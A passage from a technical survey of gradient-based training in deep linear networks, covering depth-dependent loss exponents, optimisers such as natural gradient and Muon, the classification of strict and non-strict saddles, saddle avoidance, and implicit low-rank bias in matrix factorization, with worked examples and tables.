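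Watanabe and colleagues reached a different exponent, which follows from the preconditioner. They measured training by a rescaled time $\tau$ that advances at the rate $\rho^{2-2/L}$, where $\rho$ is again the length of $W$. In that time every depth has the same loss curve, $\tau^{-\gamma}$. For hard tasks $\rho^2$ grows as $\tau^{1-\gamma}$, so

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt}\propto\tau^{(1-\gamma)(L-1)/L}, \qquad \ell\propto t^{-\gamma L/(1+\gamma(L-1))}.$$

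With $\gamma=0.4$, the exponent is 0.40 at depth 1, 0.57 at depth 2, 0.67 at depth 3 and 0.73 at depth 4, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. For easy tasks, where $\gamma>1$, the length of $W$ stays bounded and the exponent is $\gamma$ at every depth.

The two formulas agree at depth 2 but differ at greater depths. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the difference to Bordelon and Pehlevan applying a two-layer relation between weight growth and learning speed to deeper networks. The settings differ somewhat, but the depth-dependent exponent has a rigorous proof for gradient flow, and simulations support it.

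The effect is also hard to see at ordinary weight sizes, where the measured exponents approach the predicted ones only as the input dimension grows, and more slowly for deeper networks. Deeper linear networks did learn faster on a regression task built from CIFAR images, where $\gamma$ was about 0.48. ReLU networks showed a weaker version of the pattern. Deeper ones had a lower loss late in training on a task with $\gamma=0.6$, but no consistent advantage at $\gamma=1.4$.

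### Changing the optimiser

If the layer-sum matrix causes the plateau, an optimiser can remove the plateau by cancelling the matrix's effect. Natural gradient descent does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how much each weight change alters the network's predictions. For the squared loss with whitened inputs, the Fisher matrix is the Gauss-Newton part $J^TJ$. Some of its eigenvalues are zero, so the method uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero ones. In 2018 Alberto Bernacchia and co-authors derived the exact natural gradient for deep linear networks.

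Its effect on the end-to-end matrix takes one line to derive. The weights move at the rate $-(J^TJ)^+J^T\mathrm{vec}(E)$, where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse. Multiplying by $J$ gives the motion of $W$. If the rows of $J$ are linearly independent, so that small weight changes can move $W$ in every direction, the result is

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-E .$$

Every mode then approaches its target as $e^{-t}$, regardless of its strength or the network's depth. This removes the plateau and the dependence on the condition number. The same cancellation works for unwhitened data.

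With finite steps, small weights are again a problem, because the natural gradient can overshoot. In the scalar network with $L=3$, $m=1$ and all weights at 0.01, it moves each weight at a rate of about 3,300 per unit of time. A step of only 0.001 takes the weights to about 3.3 and their product to 37. Near the origin, the method therefore needs extremely small steps or some damping of the inverse.

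Shampoo is a related method that takes less computation. It rescales the gradient of each weight matrix with matrices built from past gradients. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) describes a network in which stochastic gradient descent learned one mode and then stalled, because the counterpart of the layer-sum matrix was almost zero along the remaining modes. Shampoo got the same network off the plateau.

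Muon, a recent optimiser for large models, goes further and discards the sizes of the gradient's singular values. If a weight matrix has the gradient $USV^T$, Muon's update is $-\eta\,UV^T$. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied a version without momentum at depth 2 in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. Once the layers have aligned with each other and with the target, every singular value of each layer grows by $\eta$ per step, regardless of its current size. For a target with modes of strength 4 and 1, each layer must reach the singular values 2 and 1. If they start near zero and $\eta=0.01$, this takes about 200 and 100 steps, so the weaker mode finishes first. In a scalar network of any depth, the update depends only on the gradient's sign, so positive weights grow from 0.01 to 1 in 99 steps of size 0.01 at both depth 2 and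 depth 4.

For two aligned layers, Muon's flow conserves $\sqrt{W_1W_1^T}-\sqrt{W_2^TW_2}$, the difference of their singular values rather than of the squares, as in gradient flow. This conservation law holds only after the layers align, whereas the one for gradient flow holds from the start. Both methods still end at nearly balanced weights when the weights start close to zero. Rhee and colleagues support these claims with calculations and simulations, and they credit two other groups with rigorous proofs that Muon's convergence rate does not depend on the target's condition number.

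Muon's updates have a fixed size, so it cannot diverge, but with a constant step size it cannot settle either. Each singular value ends up oscillating around its target, and convergence requires shrinking the steps, for example by halving $\eta$ each time. Large steps can also trap the weights near the origin. In the scalar network of depth 2 with a positive target, weights that start at $(-\alpha,\alpha)$ with $\eta=2\alpha$ alternate forever between that point and $(\alpha,-\alpha)$.

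## From 2016: saddle points without downward curvature

At depth 2, every saddle of a deep linear network is strict. Kawaguchi observed in 2016 that some saddles are non-strict at depth 3 and above. His main example was the point where all the weights are zero. His rank condition on the middle layers rules out non-strict saddles in some cases, but he did not determine which of the remaining saddles are non-strict or whether training can end at one.

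### Two ways to compute zero

In the scalar network of depth 3, the weights $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ both compute the zero function with loss $m^2/2$, and the gradient vanishes at both. The Hessian is zero at the origin. At $(0,1,0)$ its only nonzero entries are the two that pair $w_1$ with $w_3$, which both equal $-m$, so the eigenvalues are $m$, $-m$ and 0.

With $w_2=1$, the other two weights behave like a network of depth 2. Raising both to a small value $t$ lowers the loss by about $mt^2$. At the origin, all three weights have to grow to lower the loss, and raising them to $t$ lowers it by only about $mt^3$. For $m=1$ and $t=0.1$, the drops are 0.01 and 0.001.

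The critical points with zero output are those where at least two of the three weights are zero, so they form the three coordinate axes. Every point on the axes except the origin is a strict saddle. At $(0,\delta,0)$ the Hessian's eigenvalues are $\pm m\delta$ and 0, so the downward curvature shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does.

### The classification

Achour and colleagues gave a complete test for distinguishing the two kinds of saddle in a 2021 preprint, with a journal version in 2024. They keep Kawaguchi's assumptions of full-rank data, distinct mode strengths and an output no wider than the input. The hidden layers can have any width.

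Let $r$ be the number of modes the network has learned at a critical point, which is also the rank of $W$, and let $q$ be the smallest width. The test is as follows.

1. If the learned modes are not the $r$ strongest ones, the point is a strict saddle.
2. If they are the strongest and $r=q$, the point is a global minimum.
3. If they are the strongest and $r<q$, the point is a saddle, and the ranks of certain products of layers determine its kind.

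To find these products, arrange the layers in a circle and close it by placing $M^T$ between the first layer and the last. (For unwhitened inputs, $\Sigma_{yx}^T$ takes the place of $M^T$.) A pivot is a pair of layers $i>j$. Removing both from the circle leaves two complementary blocks,

$$W_{i-1}\cdots W_{j+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{j-1}\cdots W_1\,M^T\,W_L\cdots W_{i+1}.$$

If the two layers are neighbours, the block between them is the identity. Both blocks always have rank at least $r$, and Achour and colleagues call the pivot "tightened" if at least one has rank exactly $r$. A saddle that reaches the third step is non-strict if all its pivots are tightened, and strict otherwise.

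A network that already has the best fit of rank $r$ can lower its loss only by learning a new mode. The second-order terms change at most two layers at a time, and the new signal must pass through the layers between them, so those layers need rank beyond the $r$ dimensions already in use. The layers outside the pair must also connect to a mode the network has not learned. Such a route exists if both blocks have rank above $r$.

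The proof expands the loss to second order. If a pivot is not tightened, Achour and colleagues change only its two layers, along a direction with an adjustable scale $\beta$. The second-order coefficient of the loss is then $a\beta^2+c\beta$ with $a\ge0$ and $c\ne0$, which is negative when $\beta$ is small and opposite in sign to $c$. If all pivots are tightened, the Gauss-Newton part contributes $\lVert F\rVert^2+\lVert G\rVert^2$ for two matrices $F$ and $G$, plus other non-negative terms, and the residual part contributes $-2\langle F,G\rangle$. Their sum is $\lVert F-G\rVert^2$ plus the non-negative terms, so no direction has negative curvature.

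If three of the layers have rank $r$, all the pivots are tightened, because at least one of the three lies outside any given pair and limits the rank of its block to $r$. At depth 2, the only pivot has the blocks $I$ and $M^T$, whose ranks are both at least $q$, so non-strict saddles cannot occur.

### The test on 2×2 layers

Take three 2×2 layers, whitened inputs and the target $M=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$, so that $q=2$. The gradient vanishes at each of the following four points.

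| $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_3$ | End-to-end matrix | Loss | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | $I$ | diag(3, 1) | diag(3, 1) | 0 | global minimum |
| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | 4.5 | strict saddle |
| diag(1, 0) | $I$ | diag(3, 0) | diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | strict saddle |
| diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) | diag(3, 0) | diag(3, 0) | 0.5 | non-strict saddle |

The network that computes diag(3, 1) has learned both modes, so $r=q$ and the point is a global minimum. The network that computes diag(0, 1) has learned the weaker mode but not the stronger one. It is a strict saddle by the first step of the test, although all three layers have rank 1. Tilting the first and last layers towards the stronger mode gives a direction with curvature −2.

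The two networks that compute diag(3, 0) have both learned the stronger mode, so $r=1$, and the test has to look at the pivots.

| Pivot | Block between | Block outside | Ranks with $W_2=I$ | Ranks with $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layers 2 and 1 | $I$ | $M^TW_3=\mathrm{diag}(9,0)$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| layers 3 and 2 | $I$ | $W_1M^T=\mathrm{diag}(3,0)$ | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
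| layers 3 and 1 | $W_2$ | $M^T$ | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

With $W_2=I$, both blocks of the pivot for layers 3 and 1 have rank 2, so that pivot is not tightened and the saddle is strict. With $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, every pivot has a block of rank 1, so the saddle is non-strict.

We can confirm this by hand. If $W_2=I$, setting the lower right entries of $W_1$ and $W_3$ to $t$ changes the end-to-end matrix to $\mathrm{diag}(3,t^2)$, and the loss falls by about $t^2$. If $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, all three lower right entries have to change. Setting them to $t$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(3,t^3)$, and the loss falls by about $t^3$. The unlearned mode behaves like the scalar network at $(0,1,0)$ in the first case and at $(0,0,0)$ in the second.

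The same holds in general. Achour and colleagues show that invertible changes of basis in the hidden layers bring every critical point into a form where each middle layer is block-diagonal. One block is an $r\times r$ identity that carries the learned modes, and the other, $Z_k$, describes what the layer does with its spare units. These changes of basis preserve the type of critical point, so the test depends only on whether certain products of the spare parts are zero.

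### Best fits of lower rank

The classification implies that at every non-strict saddle, the network computes the best fit to the target among matrices of some rank $r<q$. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues had already proved this in *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) by showing that a critical point is a strict saddle if its matrix fits the target worse than the best matrix of the same rank.

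The converse is false, as the two networks that compute diag(3, 0) show. At depth 3 or more, both kinds of saddle exist for every $r$ from 0 to $q-1$. Non-strict saddles therefore occur at exactly $q$ values of the loss, one for each number of strongest modes learned. Achour and colleagues expect them to be much rarer than strict saddles with the same end-to-end matrix, because the rank conditions are demanding. In the scalar network of depth 3, the saddles form three lines, and only one point on them is non-strict.

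In the theory of training from small weights, the network passes close to best fits of increasing rank. Knowing the end-to-end matrix at one of these points is not enough to tell whether the nearby saddle is strict. Achour and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether the trajectories approach strict or non-strict saddles.

The rank test also explains one of the convergence results for wide networks. In Du and Hu's proof, the product $W_L\cdots W_2$ keeps full rank throughout training with high probability. If $r<q$, the pivot formed by the first and last layers is then never tightened, so gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddle.

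### Adam near the two kinds of saddle

To see whether the distinction matters in practice, Achour and colleagues trained linear networks of depth 5 with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The networks had 10 inputs, four hidden layers of 10 units and 4 outputs. The data were 100 pairs of random inputs and outputs, drawn independently of each other.

Half of the 20,000 runs started near a strict saddle and half near a non-strict one. The network had learned the two strongest modes at each saddle, so both saddles had the same end-to-end matrix and loss for a given dataset. They differed only in the three middle layers, which acted on the eight spare dimensions as the identity at the strict saddle and as zero at the non-strict one. Each run began at its saddle with random noise added, which changed every layer by about 10 per cent of its size.

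The escape time was the first epoch at which the loss fell below the midpoint between the critical values for two and three learned modes. Adam left the strict saddles quickly but usually took many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones. The paper shows the escape times in two histograms and gives no averages. During the long plateaus, the loss curve looked much like that of a network that had finished training.

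The experiment compares two extremes. Shrinking the identity blocks towards zero would lead from one saddle to the other through strict saddles with ever weaker downward curvature. Training that starts near these would presumably also be slow, so strictness alone does not make a saddle easy to leave.

### What almost every start avoids

Gradient flow can spend a long time near a strict saddle without converging to it. Near the saddle, the flow amplifies any deviation in a downhill direction, so a trajectory can converge to the saddle only if it has no such deviation. The starting weights that meet this condition form a set of volume zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being in it.

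Jason Lee and co-authors proved a general theorem of this kind for gradient descent with a fixed, sufficiently small step size, and Bah and colleagues extended it to gradient flow. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) covers gradient descent with changing step sizes. One of its conditions is that the step sizes add up to infinity, because otherwise the weights could stall before the deviation had grown.

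Avoiding strict saddles is only useful if training converges, and a trajectory might diverge to infinity or keep moving among a continuum of critical points. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, ruled out both possibilities for gradient flow. The loss never rises, which keeps the end-to-end matrix bounded when the inputs have full rank. Since $W_kW_k^T-W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}$ is conserved, no layer can grow without bound while another shrinks to compensate. By a theorem of Stanisław Łojasiewicz, a bounded gradient flow of an analytic function, such as a polynomial, converges to a single critical point. Bah and colleagues proved the same result assuming only that the inputs have full rank.

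They then combined convergence with saddle avoidance to show that, for almost all starting weights, gradient flow ends at a best fit of some rank $k$. This holds because any limit of rank $k$ that does not compute the best fit of that rank is a strict saddle. At depth 2, any best fit whose rank is too low for a global minimum is also a strict saddle, so almost all starting weights lead to a global minimum. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends both results to gradient descent, including with some step sizes that vary during training.

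At depth 3 and beyond, $k$ could be smaller than the largest value the network allows. Under the classification's assumptions, the only possible limits from almost every starting point are global minima and non-strict saddles.

Gradient flow can still converge to a strict saddle from exceptional starting points. Bah and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder of depth 2 with one hidden unit, in which $W_1$ starts as the leading principal component and $W_2$ as its negative. The weights then converge to exactly zero, which is a strict saddle. In a simulation of such starts, the end-to-end matrix approached zero but later moved away, probably because of rounding errors, and slowly reached the optimum.

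Balanced starting weights form a set of volume zero, so the theorem about almost all starting weights does not cover them. Bah and colleagues prove separately that for almost every starting end-to-end matrix of rank $k$, the balanced flow converges either to the best fit of rank $k$ or to a critical point of lower rank.

### The overfitting conjecture

Chitour and colleagues conjectured that, even with non-strict saddles, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, for any depth and almost all training data. They called this the "overfitting conjecture" because the network then computes the least-squares solution, which can fit noise in the training data. They proved it at depth 2 under mild conditions on the data. Bah and colleagues conjectured a stronger version for every depth that requires only full-rank inputs.

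The conservation law implies the conjecture for scalar networks of every depth. At any critical point that is not a global minimum, at least two weights, $w_i$ and $w_j$, are zero. Since $w_i^2-w_j^2$ never changes, a trajectory can converge to such a point only if $|w_i|=|w_j|$ at the start, and the set of initial weights with this property has volume zero. Similarly, a network of any width can converge to the origin only from exactly balanced weights.

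This argument does not rule out other saddles. With three 2×2 layers and the target diag(3, 1) again, there is a set of starting weights with positive volume for which $W_2^TW_2-W_1W_1^T$ and $W_3^TW_3-W_2W_2^T$ each have one positive and one negative eigenvalue. For each of these starts, there is a non-strict saddle of rank 1 with exactly the same conserved matrices, so conservation alone cannot rule out that the flow ends there.

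The depth-2 proof does not extend directly to deeper networks. It requires the flat directions of the Hessian at each critical point to be exactly the directions along the surrounding set of critical points, so that the second-order terms fully describe the nearby motion. At a non-strict saddle, the loss can also fall along a direction that is flat to second order, so the Hessian does not determine where nearby trajectories go. Chitour and colleagues concluded that a proof or disproof would need a finer, global analysis of which initializations lead to each saddle.

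Two partial results for deeper networks concern balanced starts. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent from random balanced weights near zero almost surely reaches a global minimum efficiently in a network of depth 3 or more whose size does not depend on the data. *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) studies gradient flow when one layer has a single unit, and describes the general case as a challenging open problem. The set of balanced weights has volume zero, so neither result establishes what happens from almost every start.

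Bah and colleagues also simulated autoencoders with unbalanced Gaussian initial weights at depths 2, 5 and 10, and the end-to-end matrix converged to the best fit of the largest possible rank. This agrees with the conjecture, but a few simulations could easily miss a small set of bad initial weights.

### Looking at saddles beyond second order

Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, extended saddle avoidance to some non-strict saddles. Near a saddle, they replace the weights by the distance $\rho$ from it and a unit vector $u$ for the direction. If the first non-constant term of the loss has order $k$, let $p(u)$ be its value in the direction $u$. Close to the saddle, after a rescaling of time, gradient flow becomes

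$$\frac{du}{ds}=-\nabla p(u), \qquad \frac{d\rho}{ds}=-k\,p(u)\,\rho .$$

The direction moves downhill in $p$ on the sphere of unit vectors. If it settles where $p$ is negative, $\rho$ grows and the trajectory leaves the saddle, so the trajectory can converge only if the direction settles where $p\ge0$. The proof requires the critical points of $p$ to be isolated. It also requires the Hessian of $p$ on the sphere to have a negative eigenvalue at every critical point with $p\ge0$, so that almost every direction moves away from that point. Under these two conditions, the set of starting points that converge to the saddle has volume zero.

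The scalar network with $L=3$ and $m=1$ meets both conditions at the origin. There $p(u)=-u_1u_2u_3$, which has 14 critical points on the sphere: four minima with $p<0$, four maxima with $p>0$, and six saddles on the coordinate axes with $p=0$. Almost every starting direction converges to a minimum, where all three weights grow in size and their product is positive.

The conservation law already excludes this saddle, but the new method might apply more widely because it does not need a conserved quantity. The paper proves that, for a network of any width, the origin meets the condition on the curvature of $p$ as long as the input–output covariance is not zero. The other condition, that critical directions be isolated, fails at the origin when a hidden layer has two or more units. Rotating those units leaves the loss unchanged, so the critical directions form continuous families. The paper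 conjectures that the avoidance result also holds without isolation.

Their result on the curvature condition for linear networks applies to saddles where $k$ layers are zero and the first non-constant term has order $k$. It therefore does not cover the non-strict saddle in the 2×2 example, where no layer is zero. As of late 2026, there is neither a general proof of the overfitting conjecture for depth 3 or more nor a counterexample in the literature.

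A proof would not remove the plateaus, which, as Wendin and Altafini point out, can cause training to stop too early.

For nonlinear networks, the conjecture's counterpart may be false. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) analyses two ReLU units that learn a linear function and finds continuous families of non-strict saddles. In its example, gradient descent reached a global minimum when the weights started near the origin, but converged to a non-strict saddle with positive loss when they started near 1.5 times the target vector.

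## From 2017: why training from small weights finds low-rank solutions

The saddles near small weights delay training, and when the data do not determine the end-to-end matrix, they also influence which of the fitting matrices training reaches. With only a few measurements $\langle B_i, W\rangle = y_i$, as in matrix sensing and matrix completion, many matrices give zero loss, and the one training reaches depends on the path from the starting weights. Experiments show that a path starting near zero usually ends at a low-rank matrix, even when the layers are wide enough to represent every matrix.

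### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied the symmetric case $W = UU^T$, where $U$ is square and $W$ can be any positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues). In one experiment, they took 300 random measurements of a 50×50 matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so the measurements can't determine it on their own. Gradient descent on $U$ still recovered the matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps.

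According to a 2017 conjecture, training from small weights minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This norm is a common convex substitute for the rank, and minimising it is known to recover low-rank matrices from enough measurements. The conjecture concerns gradient flow that starts from $\alpha$ times any full-rank matrix and runs to its end point. If the end point has a limit as $\alpha\to0$ and that limit fits the measurements, the limit should have the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit. The conjecture implies a corresponding result for two separate layers, $W=W_2W_1$.

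A single measurement shows where the nuclear norm comes from. Let $B=\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ and $y=2$, and start from $W=\alpha I$. The matrix stays diagonal, with entries $x_1$ and $x_2$ that must end up satisfying $x_1+2x_2=2$. Each entry grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its coefficient in the measurement, so the logarithm of $x_2$ rises twice as fast as that of $x_1$. This gives

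$$x_2 = x_1^2/\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, training ends near diag(0.01, 0.995). As $\alpha\to0$, the end point approaches diag(0, 1), which has nuclear norm 1, the smallest of any fit. Gradient descent directly on the entries of $W$, starting from zero, ends at diag(0.4, 0.8), which has rank 2 and the smallest Frobenius norm of any fit.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starting points of the form $\alpha I$ when all the measurement matrices commute ($B_iB_j=B_jB_i$). Such matrices share their eigenvectors, so the calculation above works for each eigenvalue. The measurements in matrix completion usually don't commute, so the evidence for that case came from experiments. One experiment was a grid search over 3×3 completion problems with four observed entries, covering 15 patterns of observed positions and 10,000 combinations of values for each pattern. Starting norms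 of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ led to nearly minimal nuclear norms in most solvable cases, but a starting norm of 1 did not.

Gunasekar and colleagues also fitted about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of the MovieLens site. Training two factors gave a solution with a nuclear norm of 8,876. The minimum was 8,391, and training the entries directly gave 20,912. The factors predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the solution of minimal nuclear norm did, with an error of 0.263 against 0.288. They saw similar gaps in other experiments and acknowledged that the conjecture might need to be weakened.

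### Lower rank at the cost of a larger norm

Experiments with deeper networks raised the first serious doubt about the nuclear norm explanation. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the theorem for commuting measurements to every depth. If the nuclear norm fully explained which solution training finds, adding layers should therefore make no difference. But when the paper's experiments completed random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from few observed entries, depths 3 and 4 gave much more accurate results than depth 2.

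They also compared these results with the minimiser of the nuclear norm. When many entries were observed, all the methods found the same matrix. When few entries were observed, training found matrices with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimiser, and the difference was greater at depth 3 than at depth 2. The effective rank is a continuous version of the rank, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1. It equals 2 for the singular values 1 and 1, and about 1.06 for 100 and 1.

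For balanced weights, Arora and colleagues explained the preference by extending the single-mode equation to any smooth loss. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, then a singular value $\sigma$ with singular vectors $u$ and $v$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,\langle G,\,uv^T\rangle .$$

As before, the factor $\sigma^{2-2/L}$ holds small singular values back and speeds up large ones, more strongly at greater depth.

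Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a case in which rank and norm pull in opposite directions. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every completion has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. With 0 in the blank, both are 1, and the nuclear norm is at its minimum, 2. With a large number $w$ in the blank, they are roughly $|w|$ and $1/|w|$. As $|w|$ grows, the effective rank approaches 1 and every norm grows without bound.

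At depth 2 or more, gradient flow from balanced weights cannot change the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts positive, then

$$w_{11}w_{22} > w_{12}w_{21}$$

throughout training. Fitting the data brings the right side to 1 and $w_{22}$ to 0, which forces $|w_{11}|$ towards infinity. When the loss is 0.0001, it must already exceed 70. The usual random starts have a positive determinant with probability ½, however small the weights are. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero only at depth 2 with a multiple of the identity as the starting matrix, but their experiments show the same growth in deeper networks.

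The effect also occurs when a finite rank-1 solution exists. Replacing the observed 0 with a small positive number $\epsilon$ makes a rank-1 completion possible, with $1/\epsilon$ as the missing entry. Under the same condition on the initialization, training ends at a matrix whose norm is at least of order $1/\epsilon$.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, disproved the conjecture itself with the pattern

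$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & R\\ R & ?\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R>1 .$$

For $R=2$, this is the completion problem used earlier to introduce the subject. Filling the blank with 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, $2R$, and a matrix of rank 2. Filling it with $R^2$ gives rank 1 and nuclear norm $R^2+1$. Li and colleagues proved that depth-2 training from vanishingly small weights fills in $R^2$. With $R=100$ it therefore ends at a nuclear norm of 10,001, although 200 would have been enough. (Their proof places the pattern and its transpose in a symmetric 4×4 matrix, which doubles both numbers.)

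Training from small weights does not always minimise the rank either. Suppose we observe only the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, and both are 1. If every layer starts as a small multiple of the identity, the layers stay diagonal and their product ends at the identity matrix, which has rank 2, even though the all-ones matrix also fits and has rank 1. This example depends on two directions being equally strong, a case that Li and colleagues exclude.

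### From zero to rank 1, then rank 2

Li and colleagues argued that gradient flow from tiny weights takes the same path as an algorithm they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. The algorithm first fits the data with a matrix of rank 1, then allows one more rank each time it gets stuck at a critical point that is not a global minimum.

1. **Leaving zero.** While $W$ is tiny, $G$ hardly changes. For fully observed, whitened data $-G$ is the target, and for matrix completion it is the matrix of observed entries with zeros in the blanks. The weights grow fastest along its strongest singular direction. After enough time, every other direction is negligible by comparison.
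2. **Fitting with rank 1.** The network now behaves like one with a single unit in each hidden layer. It adjusts both the size and the direction of its one mode until it can lower the loss no further. If it fits the data exactly, training ends here.
3. **Leaving the rank-1 saddle.** Otherwise $G$ is not zero, and the point is a saddle of the full network. The unused directions still carry tiny weights, which grow along the strongest singular direction of the new $-G$.
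4. **Fitting with rank 2.** The network adjusts both modes together, reaches a rank-2 saddle or a global minimum, and continues in the same way.

In the completion problem with $R=2$, the matrix $-G$ at zero has rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,0)$ and singular values of about 2.56 and 1.56. Its strongest direction is $(0.79,\,0.62)$, so the entry in the blank starts at about 0.6 times the upper left entry. As the rank-1 matrix grows, its direction turns towards $(1,2)$ and the blank reaches 4. The loss is then zero, so no second phase follows.

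Wendin and Altafini note that, with fully observed data and aligned layers, each mode at a saddle is either fitted exactly or has zero weight in at least two layers.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) described the same path in terms of the individual weights, without assuming that they are balanced. A wide network is equivalent to a network of width 1 if the weights of all the extra hidden units are zero, and gradient flow keeps those weights at zero. The best fit within the narrow network is then a saddle of the wide one, unless it is already a global minimum. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that as the starting weights are made smaller, the path approaches a chain of such saddles with widths 1, 2, 3 and so on.

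These limiting saddles are balanced because the chain starts at zero and gradient flow preserves balance. Every layer of a balanced saddle of rank $r$ has rank $r$, so by the earlier rank test, these saddles are non-strict for fully observed data at depth 3 or more. An actual run starts from weights that are small but not exactly balanced, and it may also pass close to strict saddles.

### Two modes at depths 2 and 3

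The target diag(3, 1) illustrates the effect of depth. Each layer starts as a multiple of the identity, scaled so that the end-to-end matrix starts at $10^{-6}I$ at both depths. The two modes then follow the single-mode equation independently.

| | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight in each layer | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Strong mode half learned | 2.5 | 33.1 |
| Weak mode half learned | 6.9 | 99.1 |
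| Time from strong mode at 90% to weak mode at 10% | 3.0 | 64.6 |
| Strength of weak mode when strong mode is at 90% | 0.0003 | 0.0000034 |

The weak mode takes about three times as long to learn as the strong one at both depths, because the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. At depth 2, the gap between the two learning times is not much longer than the 2.2 units of time that the weak mode takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. At depth 3, the gap is about 30 times as long as that rise.

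The last row of the table matters more for the final rank. If the end-to-end matrix starts at size $\alpha$ and the modes have strengths $\mu_1>\mu_2$, both modes grow exponentially at depth 2. By the time the network has learned the strong mode, the weak one has reached a size of order $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$, which here is $\alpha^{2/3}$. From depth 3 onwards, the weak mode has only grown by a constant factor. Solving the equation for small weights gives that factor as

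$$\left(1-\mu_2/\mu_1\right)^{-L/(L-2)},$$

which is about 3.4 at depth 3, 2.25 at depth 4 and 1.5 at very great depth. Li and colleagues conclude that going from depth 2 to 3 helps a great deal and that further layers add little.

A depth-2 network would have to start from an end-to-end matrix about 800 times smaller to leave as little of the weak mode as a depth-3 network does. This agrees with Arora and colleagues, who observed that reducing the starting weights lowered the effective rank at depth 2 but made no visible difference at depth 3. They suspected that depth 2 might match depth 3 only at starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

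Modes of similar strength are harder to separate. For a target of diag(1.1, 1) and the same start, a network of depth 2 has learned 70 per cent of the weaker mode by the time it has learned 90 per cent of the stronger one, while a network of depth 3 has learned 0.13 per cent of the weaker mode at that stage.

### Proofs for the first step, conjectures for the rest

Most of the rigorous results for general losses cover only the first step, from zero to rank 1. Li and colleagues proved this step at depth 2 for almost any direction of the small starting matrix. If a rank-1 matrix reached this way fits the data, their theorem also gives the final result of training. For the later steps, they had to assume that the path approaches each saddle with some component along the next strongest direction. At depth 3 and above, their proof requires every layer to start as a multiple of the identity.

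Jacot and colleagues proved the first step for Gaussian starting weights at fixed width, assuming that at zero $G$ has a single largest singular value. The result holds with probability 1 at depths 2 and 3. For deeper networks they proved only a probability of at least ½, because they could not rule out the path staying stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. They expect the true probability to be 1.

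They name two obstacles to proving the later steps. The first is that random starting weights almost surely avoid the bad directions for leaving zero, but the path might still arrive at the rank-1 saddle along a bad direction. Adding a little noise to the weights near each saddle would remove this problem. The second obstacle arises only at depth 3 or more. Near zero, the loss is almost a homogeneous polynomial, but at the rank-1 saddle the Hessian is positive along the mode already learned and zero along the escape directions, which makes the loss there harder to analyse.

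Experiments support the full path. Li and colleagues completed a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 from 30 per cent of its entries. With smaller starting weights, gradient descent followed the greedy algorithm more closely, and it passed much nearer to the saddles in networks of depth 3 or more than in networks of depth 2. Jacot and colleagues trained a network of depth 4 and width 100 on a 10×10 matrix of rank 3 and saw three plateaus in the loss, one for each saddle.

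More complete results exist for special networks. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, followed the whole path at depth 2 for whitened inputs. They set one layer to zero and gave the other random perpendicular columns of squared length $2\rho$. For small $\rho$, the singular directions of the network line up with those of the target within a time that does not depend on $\rho$, while the loss stays where it was. This is the "silent alignment" of the title. Learning becomes visible only at times proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$. By the time $t=s\log(1/\rho)$, the network has learned the modes stronger than

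$$\frac{1}{2s},$$

up to the number its width allows. With $\rho=10^{-8}$, for instance, it has learned the modes stronger than 2 by time 4.6. The result also justifies the older calculations for aligned layers, at least for this kind of start, because it shows the alignment arising from random weights. When the input, hidden and output dimensions grow together, the separate steps merge into a continuous process that sweeps through the target's singular values from the largest down.

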